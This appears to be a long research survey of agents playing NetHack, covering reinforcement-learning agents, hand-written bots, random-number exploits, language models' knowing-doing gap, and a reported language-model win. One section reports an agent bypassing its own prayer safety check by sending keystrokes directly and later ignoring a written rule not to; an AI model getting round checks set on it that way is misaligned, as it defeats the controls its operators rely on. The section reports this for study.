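Some of the improvement came from learning to use the interface. When Llama-3.1-8B could choose between skills and single commands, the share of skills in a typical game rose from 41% to 78% during training, largely because the model gave fewer invalid answers. When it could use only skills, it came to rely on a few, especially those for exploring, descending, fighting and opening doors.

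Tests in MiniHack support the view that the model mainly learned to get around. After training on NetHack with single commands, Llama-3.1-8B's average success rate in seven MiniHack tasks rose from 12% to 25%, and nearly all the gains came in tasks that involve finding a way through corridors. With skills, its average rose only from 57% to 62%, and it got worse at a task that requires finding and using a wand.

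Like other helpers, the skills bring human knowledge of the game into training. The library includes skills for praying, engraving "Elbereth" and identifying items at an altar. The model can infer from the name *dip_for_excalibur* alone that dipping something can produce the sword Excalibur.

### Where each method gets its knowledge

None of these trained agents comes close to winning NetHack. The table shows where their knowledge comes from.

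| Method | Reward | Demonstrations | Pretrained text | Own play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agents, Küttler and colleagues | one task reward, sometimes with a bonus for novelty | none | none | 1 billion steps |
| Controller with mixed rewards, Matthews and colleagues | five rewards chosen by people | none | none | 40 billion steps |
| Copying human games, Hambro and colleagues | none, or the game's score | 1.5 million games with guessed keypresses | none | none, or 1.5 billion steps |
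| Copying a bot, *NetHack is Hard to Hack* | none, or the game's score | about 110,000 games with strategy labels | none | none, or reinforcement learning after or alongside copying |
| Motif, Klissarov and colleagues | a language model's preferences, with or without a task reward | none to copy, but messages from another agent's games | Llama 2, used only to create the reward | reinforcement learning |
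| Trained language models with 78 written skills, Cupiał and colleagues | the game's score | none, or 1,024 games by Gemma-4-31B | the playing model's own training text | 264 rounds of reinforcement learning |

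## Bots and searches that use the source code, the random numbers or saved states

Two hand-written bots won NetHack years before any language model did. Their programmers supplied the rules, and one bot could also predict the game's random numbers. Since then, a software company has built a search that finds winning games within minutes.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The NetHack Challenge, a competition at the 2021 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested hand-written bots and trained agents in the same way. According to the organisers' report, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, every program had to play the full game, using the full keyboard, with varying roles, races, alignments and genders.

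From June to October, entrants could test their programs on 512 games at a time. The best 15 entries in each track then played 4,096 games each in a final test. The organisers ranked programs by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score. The game and the entrant's program ran in separate containers that exchanged only observations and actions, so a program couldn't tamper with the game.

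Nobody ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. Each test ran thousands of games, so luck had little effect on the result. A median doesn't rise when an already good game gets better, so entrants gained most by helping weak characters such as tourists. Some programs kept their characters on the first dungeon level, and some saved computing time by quitting a game once the score was high enough.

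Hand-written bots took the first three places in the competition. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural track. Hambro and colleagues report that its mean score was close to five times RAPH's. These figures probably understate the advantage of hand-written rules, because RAPH used a neural network only for fighting. Hand-written rules handled eating, exploring and the inventory, and decided when the network took over. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* reports a more than fourfold gap in median scores for the same competition, perhaps because it compares AutoAscend with an agent that used a network throughout.

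AutoAscend was still far from winning. NetHack players regard a score below 2,000 as a beginner's, and the lowest possible score for a winning game is 12,200. In a sample of 20,000 winning human games, the average was 6.98 million. About one in 20 of AutoAscend's valkyries scored more than 30,000. AutoAscend's median score would place it in the top 7% of the human players in Hambro and colleagues' dataset, largely because most human games end early.

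### What AutoAscend's programmers knew

According to Jeurissen and colleagues, AutoAscend stays on the first level until the hero reaches experience level 8 and then descends quickly. Its strategies can interrupt one another. If a monster appears while the hero is exploring, the fighting strategy takes over, and if the hero is badly hurt, the healing strategy interrupts the fight. To choose an action in a fight, the code scores 34 options: moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in each of eight directions, waiting, and writing "Elbereth".

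Many of these strategies depend on facts that a player would otherwise have to learn from accidents or spoilers.

| Fact about NetHack | What AutoAscend does with it |
|---|---|
| Hitting a floating eye can paralyse the hero | avoids attacking it hand-to-hand |
| A guard leads a trespasser out of a vault, but not with the gold | drops the gold and follows the guard |
| A long sword dipped in a fountain can become Excalibur | dips long swords in fountains |
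| The way to Sokoban is one level below the Oracle | uses this to find the right level |
| Holy water, wolfsbane or prayer cures lycanthropy | uses one of the three |
| Weapons and monsters follow fixed damage formulas | calculates damage from NetHack's code and wiki data |

The same behaviour in the vault can have different origins. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 had to find its own way to drop its gold, whereas AutoAscend's programmers had prepared for the situation.

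AutoAscend does draw conclusions about the current game. To identify an unknown object, it combines shop prices, the effects of engraving with a wand, and elimination. Once it has identified the pink potion, for example, it rules out that kind for potions of other colours. This is valid reasoning from evidence, but the programmers supplied the method and the table of prices. Networks trained to imitate AutoAscend learned from its moves, and in some cases from labels for its current strategy, but not from the calculations behind them.

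Its prayer rule is an example of a spoiler written into code. The hero prays when hunger reaches the "fainting" stage, but never within 500 turns of the previous prayer. A hero this hungry can pray safely once the prayer timeout is 200 or less. With normal Luck the timeout falls by one each turn, so the rule works whenever the previous prayer set it to 700 or less. In the final test, an angry god killed the hero in 204 of at most 12,288 games, or roughly 2%.

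The rule is safe, but the bot could often have prayed sooner, because the same limit already applies at the earlier stage, "weak". Waiting makes food and prayers last longer, but a hero who faints is helpless. AutoAscend's heroes fainted in 93% of their games, and 32% of the games ended while the hero was unconscious from hunger, so knowing the rules didn't guarantee a good policy.

The organisers thought hand-written bots won partly because programmers could easily add what they knew about NetHack, whereas nobody had a good way to give a reinforcement-learning agent the contents of the wiki. They suggested that future competitions encourage entrants to use the wiki and the source code.

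### BotHack's win in 2015

BotHack had already won an older version of the game. According to krajj7's *BotHack*, its programmer began in March 2014 and had a simple bot running a month later. That bot wandered around the first level until it was starving. Because it had no rule about waiting between prayers, it then prayed for food until its god killed it.

krajj7 then added knowledge piece by piece, adapting monster data from the bot Saiph and item data from TAEB. By October 2014, the bot could complete the game in NetHack's debug mode if it started with overpowered equipment. It collected the three objects for the final ritual without using any debug commands itself. A ritual that might take a person years to work out was thus in the code three months before the bot could win a normal game. For a programmer who has read the spoilers, the ritual is a fixed list of steps, while keeping an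 ordinary hero alive requires good decisions in thousands of different situations.

By the end of December, BotHack was reaching the castle fairly regularly in normal games and had finished the Quest, but a powerful demon killed it in its best game. krajj7 then added pudding farming, and on 25 January 2015 the bot won. According to NetHackWiki's *Bot*, this was the first ascension by a bot.

NetHackWiki's *Pudding farming* describes a trick in which players repeatedly split a black pudding and killed the copies to get corpses for sacrifice and huge numbers of useful items. According to NetHackWiki, cloned monsters have not left such items since NetHack 3.6.0, so the trick would be of little use in NLE, which runs version 3.6.6.

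*LuckyMera* (2023), a study of software for building NetHack bots, attributes BotHack's success mostly to this exploit. The timing supports that view, since the win came with the same update that added the farming. But the bot had already finished the Quest and cleared many levels of the underworld without farming, so the exploit can't explain all of its success. Slightly modified versions also won with a samurai and a knight in June 2015. Their win rate is unknown without the number of games they lost.

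### Turning chance into choice

NetHack's random numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that produces each number from an internal state and then updates that state. The seed, which sets the starting state, completely determines the sequence, even though the numbers look random. TAEB's *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009) lists some of the things that depend on these numbers, including a minotaur's damage, the identity of each potion and whether a fountain grants a wish.

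The sequence works like a long list of numbers that the game reads from top to bottom. Suppose a fountain grants a wish only on a number that comes up once in 1,000 times. An ordinary player needs 1,000 tries on average, and each try takes game time and may go wrong. A player who knows the list might see that the right number is 700 places away. If the player can use up the first 699 numbers harmlessly, the first try at the fountain will grant the wish.

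According to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator*, some actions use up random numbers without taking any game time. A player called Adeon exploited this in 2009 on the public server nethack.alt.org. The server had seeded its generator with the current time, which is easy to guess. Its operators switched to an unpredictable seed and made the generator restart from a new one periodically.

An unpredictable seed can still be identified afterwards if there are few enough possibilities. In 2019, as Aransentin, Breggan and colleagues describe in *SWAGGINZZZ*, a bot of that name won on the same server using version 3.6.1. The seed had 32 bits, so it could take 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values. The method worked as follows:

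1. The bot's makers chose a human tourist, because tourists start with many random things, such as between 1 and 1,000 gold pieces, a stack of darts and various kinds of food.
2. They had calculated the starting possessions and attributes for every seed in advance and stored them in a sorted database of about 100 GB. Finding the matching seed took at most 32 lookups.
3. With the seed, they started an identical game on their own computer. A person played the opening there, retrying after each death, until the hero reached a fountain beside a wall.
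4. From there, the bot took over. It made a copy of the running game and tried to complete one phase, such as getting a wish. If it failed, it discarded the copy, used up one random number by walking into the wall, and tried again.
5. When an attempt succeeded, the bot repeated its moves in the main game and went on to the next phase.

The hero made 90 wishes and won in 2,087 turns. The game took 7 minutes and 15 seconds, and for about six of those minutes the hero on the server stood still while a person searched for the fountain. The bot consisted of about 3,000 lines of if-statements. In the Sanctum, it made a fixed series of jumps without using the map, then checked whether it had the Amulet. This nearly always failed, but the bot could repeat it until it worked.

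The prediction had to be exact, so Aransentin and colleagues started a new game whenever the local copy stopped matching the server's game. Their win therefore doesn't show how often the method succeeded. One cause of mismatches was a nest of ants whose species depends on the game's starting time instead of the random numbers. Ryan and colleagues report that the developers quickly removed the free actions that made this kind of control possible.

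A software bug can also substitute for skill. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker describes topping a NetHack 5.0 leaderboard after a language model found a crash that duplicated items.

### What control of the seed allows in NLE

Researchers can set the seed in NLE, so they can study one game repeatedly. The same keys produce the same game every time if nothing reseeds the random number generator and the starting time doesn't affect the game.

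Being able to replay a game exactly is useful for finding bugs, but it would also let someone cheat in an evaluation. An agent could die on turn 2,000, restart with the same seed, repeat its first 1,990 turns and then do something else. It wouldn't need a saved game, because the seed and the list of keys are enough to recreate any moment. It could also learn where the stairs are and what the pink potion does in one attempt, then use that knowledge in the next. Küttler and colleagues' evaluation rules prohibit this, since they forbid manipulating the random numbers during a test. Using fresh seeds is a further safeguard.

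### The claim that no machine had won

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026) says that ascension "has never been achieved by a non-human agent". This is wrong, because BotHack won the game in 2015. The organisers of the 2021 challenge were more careful, writing only that, to their knowledge, no bot had won version 3.6.6.

| Winner | Date | Version | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
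| BotHack | January 2015 | before 3.6.0 | hand-written rules and pudding farming |
| SWAGGINZZZ | 2019 | 3.6.1 | predicted random numbers and retries on a copy |
| GPT-6 Astra, in Kenny's experiment | September 2026 | 3.6.7 | a language model with access to the source code |

In early 2026, it would have been defensible to make the narrower claim that no agent trained by reinforcement learning, and no language model, had won. That fact is more relevant to a study of learning agents. BotHack shows that an ordinary program with enough rules could win, but the broader claim suggests that winning requires some ability that machines lacked.

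### Searching for a winning path

In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues reported that Antithesis can find a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. On the seeds where it succeeds, the median time is under two minutes. Antithesis tests software by automatically exploring what a program can do. Their company, also called Antithesis, sells the product, so the result also serves as advertising.

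In *My quest to see all of Tetris*, Grieser (2026) explains how the company's tool plays console games. It starts from a known state of the game, tries short runs of random inputs, and records any resulting state that looks interesting for the goal. Later it returns to those states and tries something else. To save memory, it stores only some states in full and recreates the others by replaying the inputs that led to them. Grieser says the company's software can recreate any moment in arbitrary programs in the same way.

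This search resembles Go-Explore, the method that new dungeons in every episode were meant to defeat. New dungeons don't prevent this kind of search if it can return to an earlier moment of the same game. dwangoAC, who makes tool-assisted speedruns, had the same idea and in 2010 began building a tool for NetHack that could save and restore the state of a whole virtual computer.

Saved states make a game much easier to win. Suppose a game consists of 50 dangerous stages, and the player survives each with the same probability, independently of the others. Someone who plays once has to survive all 50 in a row, while someone who can save after each stage only has to repeat the stage they failed.

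| Chance of surviving a stage | Chance of winning a game played once | Average number of stage attempts with saved states |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 56 |
| 50% | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 500 |

In the last row, a player who would never win an ordinary game finishes after 500 short attempts. Real searches are harder, because a saved state can be a dead end. A hero who converted to another god before the Quest can't win, however often the search retries the later parts of the game. A good search therefore keeps many earlier states and needs a way to recognise the promising ones.

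The 80% figure is a proportion of seeds, not a win rate in the usual sense. Grieser says the company normally counts a game as beaten once it has found a series of inputs that wins. A search can meet that standard after thousands of deaths. In NLE, an agent that dies on its first attempt has lost, even if another series of keys would have won the same game. The result therefore can't be compared with the 1.5% of recorded human games that ended in ascension.

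The median covers only the seeds that the search solved, so about 40% of all seeds finished in under two minutes. Elapsed time is a poor measure of the amount of computing, because many copies of a game can run at once. Grieser usually runs 32 for console games. The seeds still unsolved at the five-minute limit can probably be solved too, since NetHackWiki credits expert players with showing that nearly every game is winnable.

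Ryan and colleagues contrast their result with earlier wins by machines, which they say depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. That description doesn't fit SWAGGINZZZ, which played a tourist, one of the weakest roles. But their result covers far more seeds than a single win, and it suggests that most dungeons contain a winning route that a computer can find quickly.

Ryan and colleagues compare the tool to a programming language in which someone describes part of a task and the search fills in the rest. They say capable AI agents have used it to beat NetHack in as little as 30 seconds. Random keys alone are unlikely to explain this speed. Whoever writes the description can include knowledge from the wiki or the source code, such as the order of the steps in the final ritual. The search then only has to find moves that carry out each step in the current dungeon.

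A program can therefore win NetHack without inferring any of the game's rules during play. BotHack worked out facts about the current game, such as what an unknown scroll was, but krajj7 had supplied the rules. SWAGGINZZZ had to understand even less about its surroundings, because it could keep jumping blindly until it came out with the Amulet.

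## What language models know about NetHack and what they do with it

A language model's training text usually includes writing about NetHack, so researchers can ask a model about a rule and then watch whether it follows that rule in play. In 2024, models often failed to act on facts about the game that they stated correctly when asked, which *BALROG* called a knowing-doing gap. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when researchers asked about it, yet its heroes often died from eating it.

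### A quiz on five beginners' mistakes

To study the gap, the team asked seven models five questions about mistakes a new player might make. They compared each answer with the players' wiki and noted whether the model concluded that the action was a bad idea. They then checked whether the model avoided the mistake in its own games, leaving out cases where the situation never came up. The last column of the table includes models whose conclusion was only partly right.

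| Mistake | Consequence | Models that made it in play | How many of these had recognised it as a mistake in the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | blindness, hallucination or death | 5 of 7 | 5 |
| Eating too much | the hero may choke to death | 2 of 7 | 0 |
| Climbing the stairs on level 1 | the game ends | 6 of 7 | 2 |
| Making a monster invisible | the monster is harder to fight | 1 of 1 | 1 |
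| Praying to an angry god | the god punishes the hero | 1 of 2 | 1 |

That gives 24 cases in which to compare the quiz with the play. The model made the mistake while playing in 15 of them. In nine of those, it had recognised the mistake in the quiz, so they are examples of the knowing-doing gap. In the other six, it had also drawn the wrong conclusion in the quiz, so ignorance could explain the mistake.

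*BALROG* presents leaving the dungeon as an example of models failing to act on what they know, but its grades support this for only two of the six models that left. Eating rotten food is better evidence, because all seven models at least partly recognised that they should avoid it and five ate it anyway.

The quiz probably overstates what the models knew. The right conclusion is always to avoid the action, and the wording of questions such as "Is it a good idea to pray to an angered god in NetHack?" hints at that answer. A model that knew nothing about the game could get all five conclusions right by being cautious. A harder quiz would also include actions that sound risky but are safe, such as a first prayer on turn 150 by a hero with three hit points and normal Luck.

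### Why a model may not use a fact it knows

A quiz question about rotten food says that the food is rotten, but during the game the model reads only that the hero is standing on a jackal corpse. The corpse's appearance doesn't reveal its age, and the kill may no longer be among the 16 observations that the standard *BALROG* agent receives. Some of the deaths may therefore come from poor memory, because the model knew that old corpses are dangerous but couldn't tell that this one was old. A careful player avoids the problem by eating only what they have just killed, but a model has to adopt that policy before the hero gets hungry.

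The models may have left the dungeon because they failed to recall, while playing, that this was a mistake. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had both recognised the mistake when the quiz brought it up, but nothing in the game warned them about it, and their instructions listed going up a staircase as an available action. Missing information doesn't explain the error, because the screen always shows the current level.

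A reminder isn't always enough, however. Some models' heroes died from overeating even though the instructions advised against it. Other failures had little to do with facts about NetHack. In fights, for example, heroes often ended up in a corner.

The gap shows that knowing a rule isn't enough to play well, but the knowledge may still be necessary. Suppose a model survives a certain danger in one game out of ten when it knows the rule, and never when it doesn't. It usually fails even with the knowledge, but all its successes depend on it. A low score from a well-informed model therefore doesn't prove that outside knowledge has little effect on scores.

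Evidence that a rule is unnecessary would have to come from a model that plays well without knowing the rule. One possible case is Gemini 1.5 Flash, which drew the wrong conclusion about overeating in the quiz but did not fail that test in play. This is weak evidence, because a hero who dies early may never have enough food to choke on.

### NetPlay and the effect of instructions

NetPlay, an early language-model agent from 2024, shows how much a model's play can change when people tell it which facts to act on. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to choose from ready-made skills, one of which explored a level using AutoAscend's method. Its memory held about 500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

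Jeurissen and colleagues first told NetPlay only to win the game. As a control, they wrote a bot that used the same skills but followed seven fixed rules, such as fighting nearby enemies, healing when health falls below 60% and eating when hungry. Every agent played a Valkyrie.

After watching NetPlay fail, the researchers wrote a guide and tested NetPlay again with it. In the guide, they told it to stay on the first two levels until the hero reached experience level 8 and to eat only the corpses of freshly killed monsters. They also explained how to use altars and avoid some common interface problems.

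| Agent | Games | Average score | Average dungeon level | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetPlay without the guide | 20 | 285 | 2.6 | 1,292 |
| NetPlay with the guide | 10 | 405 | 2.0 | 2,627 |
| Bot with seven rules | 100 | 250 | 2.4 | 1,306 |
| AutoAscend | 100 | 11,342 | 4.0 | 21,170 |

Without the guide, NetPlay scored only 35 points more than the simple bot. Scores varied so much from game to game that this difference has a standard error of about 52 points, if the spreads in the paper are standard deviations, as their size suggests. GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of NetHack therefore gave NetPlay no clear advantage over the bot's seven rules. Jeurissen and colleagues thought a few changes would put the bot ahead of NetPlay.

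Most of the unguided games ended because NetPlay got stuck. The researchers stopped a game after ten calls to the model without the game's clock advancing. This often happened when a shopkeeper or another peaceful creature stood in the way. Walking into the creature brought up a prompt to confirm the attack. NetPlay sensibly declined, but then tried to walk through the creature again because it couldn't find another way to reach its goal. The next most common failures were deaths from eating rotten corpses, fighting with low health and being outnumbered.

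NetPlay's games lasted about twice as long with the guide. The agent ate fresh corpses, and it prayed when the hero was hungry or badly hurt. If GPT-4 Turbo already knew that old corpses are dangerous, the guide helped by turning that fact into a rule for play. But the researchers changed several things at once. The guide also warned about the time limit and about getting stuck behind peaceful creatures, and it kept the hero on the safer levels. Many heroes couldn't find enough corpses there and starved.

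Small tests with custom levels show the effect of guidance more clearly. Each version of a test had five runs.

| Task | Successes without help | Successes with help | What the help said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put four objects in a magic bag | 1 | 3 | how to use the menus |
| Hit a statue with a wand | 1 | 5 | stand next to the statue and aim at it |
| Carry two heavy objects past monsters | 1 | 4 | kill the monsters first and carry one object at a time |
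| Get past a boulder in a corridor | 1 | 5 | remove the boulder with a wand or pickaxe |
| Escape from a sealed room | 3 | 5 | a hint engraved on the floor |

Help raised the total from 7 to 22 successes out of 25. The boulder task also had an intermediate version, in which the researchers told NetPlay to remove any boulders in its path but not how. It succeeded in three of five runs, often by kicking the boulder, seeing that this failed and then trying a pickaxe or a wand. With so few runs, the rise from one success to three could be chance, but it fits the view that the model could find a method once someone had pointed out the problem.

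Jeurissen and colleagues removed the word "NetHack" from these tests to reduce the influence of the model's knowledge of the game. This was a weak safeguard, because objects such as a bag of holding or a wand of digging could still cue what the model had learned about the game.

### An agent that bypassed its own safety check

The gap persists in newer models. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of how agents improve through experience, describes a NetHack agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The agent had a program that blocked risky prayers, but the agent could bypass it by sending keystrokes directly to the game.

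Early on, the agent dug down to dungeon level 11 with a hero still at experience level 1. When the hero had 3 of 18 hit points left, the agent prayed through direct keystrokes, and the hero died. Three hit points count as major trouble, so the prayer probably failed because the prayer timeout was too high, though Luck or another hidden number may have been the cause. The agent's files later included a rule to pray only through the program. At a later stage, the agent waited until the program allowed a prayer, then prayed with the hero at 8 of 94 hit points, and the hero returned to full health.

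This agent had a program that could apply the rule for safe prayer, so it didn't need to recall the rule. At first, though, it didn't use the program. *Agent Plasticity* reports that later versions of the agent, despite the written instruction, still sometimes bypassed the check and died while praying.

### The first recorded win by a language model

On 21 September 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public server. As far as Kenny could determine, no language-model agent had done so before. Its character, a dwarven Valkyrie named CodexDelver, ascended after 37,140 turns. This was the agent's third attempt, and the first had come close to winning.

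Kenny had been trying for some time to get language models to play NetHack. Kenny, who has still never won the game, ended the January post about Glyphbox by wondering whether a model would win first.

For the September games, the agent wrote its own harness. It played through a text terminal, with some added structure in the observations. It could send several keys at once, with safeguards against blindly repeating one, and it wrote helper programs for the tedious parts of the game. It kept its memory in files instead of one very long conversation.

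Files make sense for a game this long. A standard text screen has 24 × 80 = 1,920 characters, so one screen for each of 37,140 turns would be about 71 million characters. The *BALROG* team estimated that a record of one human game can take more than 700,000 tokens, so it did not show its models complete games as examples. An agent with files can write down the turn of its last prayer and look it up thousands of turns later. The team had suggested in 2024 that some kind of memory might help narrow the knowing-doing gap.

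The agent also had access to NetHack's source code while it played. Jeurissen and colleagues had considered giving NetPlay access to the wiki, but expected that it would be hard to find the right information for each situation. Source code has the same problem, since a player has to recognise which rule matters before looking it up. The code also contains no map of the current dungeon, and on a public server the agent couldn't copy a saved game and restore it after dying.

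The win required very few serious mistakes. If the risk of death were the same on every turn, an agent with a one-in-three chance of surviving 37,140 turns would die about once every 34,000 turns. NetPlay's games lasted 1,292 turns on average without the guide. Game length alone doesn't measure difficulty well, though. AutoAscend averaged 21,170 turns in the comparison with NetPlay, more than half the length of the winning game, but reached only dungeon level 4 on average. CodexDelver, by contrast, had to survive in the deepest parts of the dungeon and then on the planes beyond it.

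Kenny considers NetHack a useful test because knowing what to do in the game is so different from doing it. A model may explain how a monster works and then fail to apply the explanation. On this view, the win is important because the agent used its knowledge throughout a long game. The win also changed Kenny's mind about the need for a handmade harness.

The win is easier to check than a score that only a researcher reports, because the game has a public record. Kenny links to the server's summary and lets readers explore all three runs, including the two losses.

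### Why the same model did worse on BALROG

*PRO-LONG* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best progression score in five *BALROG* games was 20.61%. A win counts as 100%, so the same model did far better in Kenny's experiment. The table compares Kenny's setup with the benchmark's default for new models. Some rows would change if GPT-6 Astra's entry used its own method instead of the default, which the benchmark also allows.

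| | Kenny's experiment | *BALROG* default |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | files | the last 16 observations |
| Tools | programs the agent wrote, and several keys at once | none, and one action per call |
| Source code | available | not available |
| Character | dwarven Valkyrie | assigned by the benchmark |
| Budget | calls for play, writing code and consulting sources | one call for each action |
| Game | NetHack 3.6.7 on a public server | NetHack 3.6.6 in NLE |

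Any of these differences could have affected the result, though the small change in version is probably the least important. Because all six changed together, two results can't show how much each contributed. Testing every combination would take 2⁶ = 64 setups, each with enough games to measure a win rate.

Changing one thing at a time would take fewer tests but could be misleading, because the effects of some changes depend on others. For example, source code is of little use to an agent that has no tool for opening it. Suppose an agent wins no games with the source code alone, 5% with tools alone and 30% with both. The source code then adds 25 percentage points to the win rate if the agent has tools and nothing if it doesn't, so no single figure describes its effect.

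GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC Prize come closer to isolating the effect of memory. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The amount of reasoning also differed, but the lower score came from the higher setting. The higher-scoring run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. The way a harness preserves a model's earlier work can therefore greatly affect its score, but the size of the effect may be quite different in NetHack.

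Luck could also have contributed. Kenny's first attempt came close to winning, so it presumably got further than any of the five benchmark games. If the two setups were equally good, there would be a 3/28 (about 11%) chance that the best two of these eight games were both among Kenny's three. A real difference is therefore likely, but chance can't be ruled out. The calculation also treats the games as independent, although the agent may have improved its tools between attempts.

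The two results therefore show only that GPT-6 Astra's performance in NetHack can vary enormously with test conditions. They don't show that the model needed the source code to win, or that *BALROG* had underestimated the model's reasoning.

### How impressive the win was

Ryan and colleagues, who have a competing product to sell, are less impressed than Kenny. They count GPT-6 Astra's win among the "skin-of-their-teeth affairs" that they attribute to lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. They believe nobody before them had built a system that could win quickly and reliably with any character.

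The criticism of the role is fair. Jeurissen and colleagues tested NetPlay as a Valkyrie because, they say, most agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge did best in that role.

The claim about lucky seeds has less support. A single win can't show whether the dungeon was unusually easy. To find out, other players or bots would have to play the same dungeon, or the agent would have to win in several others. The near-win on the first attempt suggests that the agent could get far in more than one dungeon, which counts against the idea that one lucky dungeon explains everything.

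GPT-6 Astra needed more than access to the rules to win. AutoAscend also relied on known rules and never won in the 2021 final. Astra had to choose which rules to look up, turn some of them into working programs and keep track of its plans until the end. Its win is therefore strong evidence that an agent can carry out a long task with known rules. BotHack had also won with known rules, but its programmer had written them into the code.

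The agent won one of three games, which leaves its reliability very uncertain. Kenny can therefore be right about the achievement even if Ryan and colleagues are right that no language model wins consistently. The win is much weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra can discover how NetHack works, because the agent had little need to work out the rules from play. It could look up the limits for prayer or the steps of the final ritual in the source code, and it may have known many of them before the game began.

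## Learning from one game to the next

An agent that works out NetHack's rules by playing should do better in its later games than in its first. The standard *BALROG* agent can't show this, because it starts each game with no record of earlier ones. In a repeated-game test, the same agent plays several games in a row and keeps something from each, such as notes, learned skills or a full transcript.

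### Five games with a complete log

*PRO-LONG* ran such a test on the full game. One agent plays five games in a row, which together make up a lifetime:

1. The harness adds every observation, action and result to a text file. The agent can search this file with ordinary programming tools, for instance to find out when it last prayed.
2. The agent sends up to 30 actions at a time. The harness cuts the batch short if the hero takes damage or changes level, if a new monster appears, or if a single action uses up several turns.
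3. A game ends when the hero dies or after 20,000 actions. The next game then begins, and the file stays.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same models without the log. These agents received the current screen and could save their own notes and helper programs, so the test compares a complete record with whatever an agent chose to save.

The table shows the best progression score in each lifetime, averaged over all lifetimes.

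| Model | Lifetimes with and without log | With log | Without log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 each | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 each | 11.3% | 5.1% |

The log gave only a modest advantage after one game, so most of the gap appeared later. GPT-5.6 improved steadily over the five games. Kimi K3 stayed weak for longer. Its highest score in any lifetime with a log was 12.6% after three games, then rose to 37.9% over games four and five. GPT-5.6's best lifetime reached 40.8%, about twice GPT-6 Astra's best game on the *BALROG* leaderboard, though Astra had no earlier games to draw on.

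### How the gap could widen without learning

A best-so-far score can't fall. An agent that scores 3, 20, 4, 2 and 5 in five games has best-so-far scores of 3, 20, 20, 20 and 20, which looks like lasting progress even though the last three games went badly.

The difference between two agents can also grow when neither learns. Suppose every game scores either 3% or 20%. An agent with a log always has a one in four chance of the higher score in each game, and an agent without a log always has a one in ten chance.

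| | With log | Without log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average after one game | 7.3% | 4.7% | 2.6 points |
| Average best score after five games | 16.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 points |

The log helps this imaginary agent only within each game, yet the gap more than doubles. *PRO-LONG* found something similar on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where the log's advantage grew with the number of runs counted, even though the runs shared no information.

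Kimi K3's best game came late, which is also weak evidence that it learned from earlier games. If the order of games made no difference, the best of its 75 games would still have a 40% chance of being one of the 30 fourth and fifth games.

The plots of individual lifetimes are more persuasive. Several lifetimes with a log began with one or two games below 5% and later reached 20% to 40%, while most of those without a log stayed near the bottom. The log made little difference in first games, so the later scores are unlikely to reflect only a better chance of a good game from the start. Something useful probably carried over from earlier games.

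Per-game averages would test this more directly. A researcher would average the results of all the first games, then all the second games, and so on up to the fifth. The averages should rise if the agents learned. An agent with one lucky game and four bad ones would no longer appear to improve.

### What the same seed gives away

Even a rising average would not show what the agents had learned, because all five games in a lifetime use the same seed. At each restart, the agents received a message that "a new attempt has started from the same seed" and an instruction to use what they had learned. The instructions for the agent with a log also included a suggestion to track explored routes and stairs.

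NetHack makes some of its random choices before the first move, including the layout of the first level, the appearance of each potion and wand, and the depth of landmarks such as the Oracle. These choices are the same in every game of a lifetime, so an agent doesn't have to identify the same potion twice.

Deeper levels are less predictable because the random numbers that shape them depend on what has happened before the hero arrives. An agent that plays the first level differently will usually find a different second level, unless the software fixes level generation separately. Remembering the first level's map isn't enough to reach a depth from which 40% of human players went on to win.

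Unless something reseeds the random number generator, a complete log would let an agent replay an earlier game until shortly before the hero's death and then do something else. NLE's evaluation rules forbid such replays. Lifetimes ran to more than 24,000 actions, about 4,800 per game, so replaying an average game would take at least 160 batches. Replays would appear in the published logs as long runs of identical actions in successive games.

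In one logged game, the hero has 11 of 40 hit points left and is standing next to a troll. The agent zaps the troll with a wand of polymorph, which turns a monster into another kind. The wand is its best resource here, and using it is sensible whether the agent identified it in that game or in an earlier one. But if the agent recognised the wand from an earlier game, it would be relying on a fact that a new seed would have made useless.

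The agents also had less to discover than readers might infer from the scores, because their instructions warned them about old corpses, the upward staircase on the first level and the long wait between prayers, and recommended engraving "Elbereth". Two of these warnings cover mistakes from *BALROG*'s quiz, so avoiding those mistakes in a later game would not show that an agent had learned from an earlier one.

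A lifetime of five games is too short for an agent to learn most hidden mechanics by counting outcomes, since comparing two ways of handling one danger took 34 trials in the earlier example. The agent can still learn a rule with an obvious result, or a general lesson such as not to go deeper into the dungeon before the hero is strong enough.

### Testing what carries over to new conditions

Testing agents on a new seed could separate lessons about one dungeon from lessons about the game. After four games on one seed, each agent would play a fifth on either the same seed or a new one, with and without its log. If the log helps as much on the new seed as on the original, the agent has learned something general, but if it helps only on the original, the agent mostly learned about that dungeon.

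*Skill Set Optimization* (Nottingham, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of comparison in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. The method gave GPT-4 short written instructions drawn from its own earlier attempts. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, over 18 kinds of task.

| How GPT-4 practised | Average score |
|---|---|
| No learning between attempts | 29.6 |
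| Five attempts at the version used in the test | 83.7 |
| 30 attempts at other versions of the task | 60.1 |

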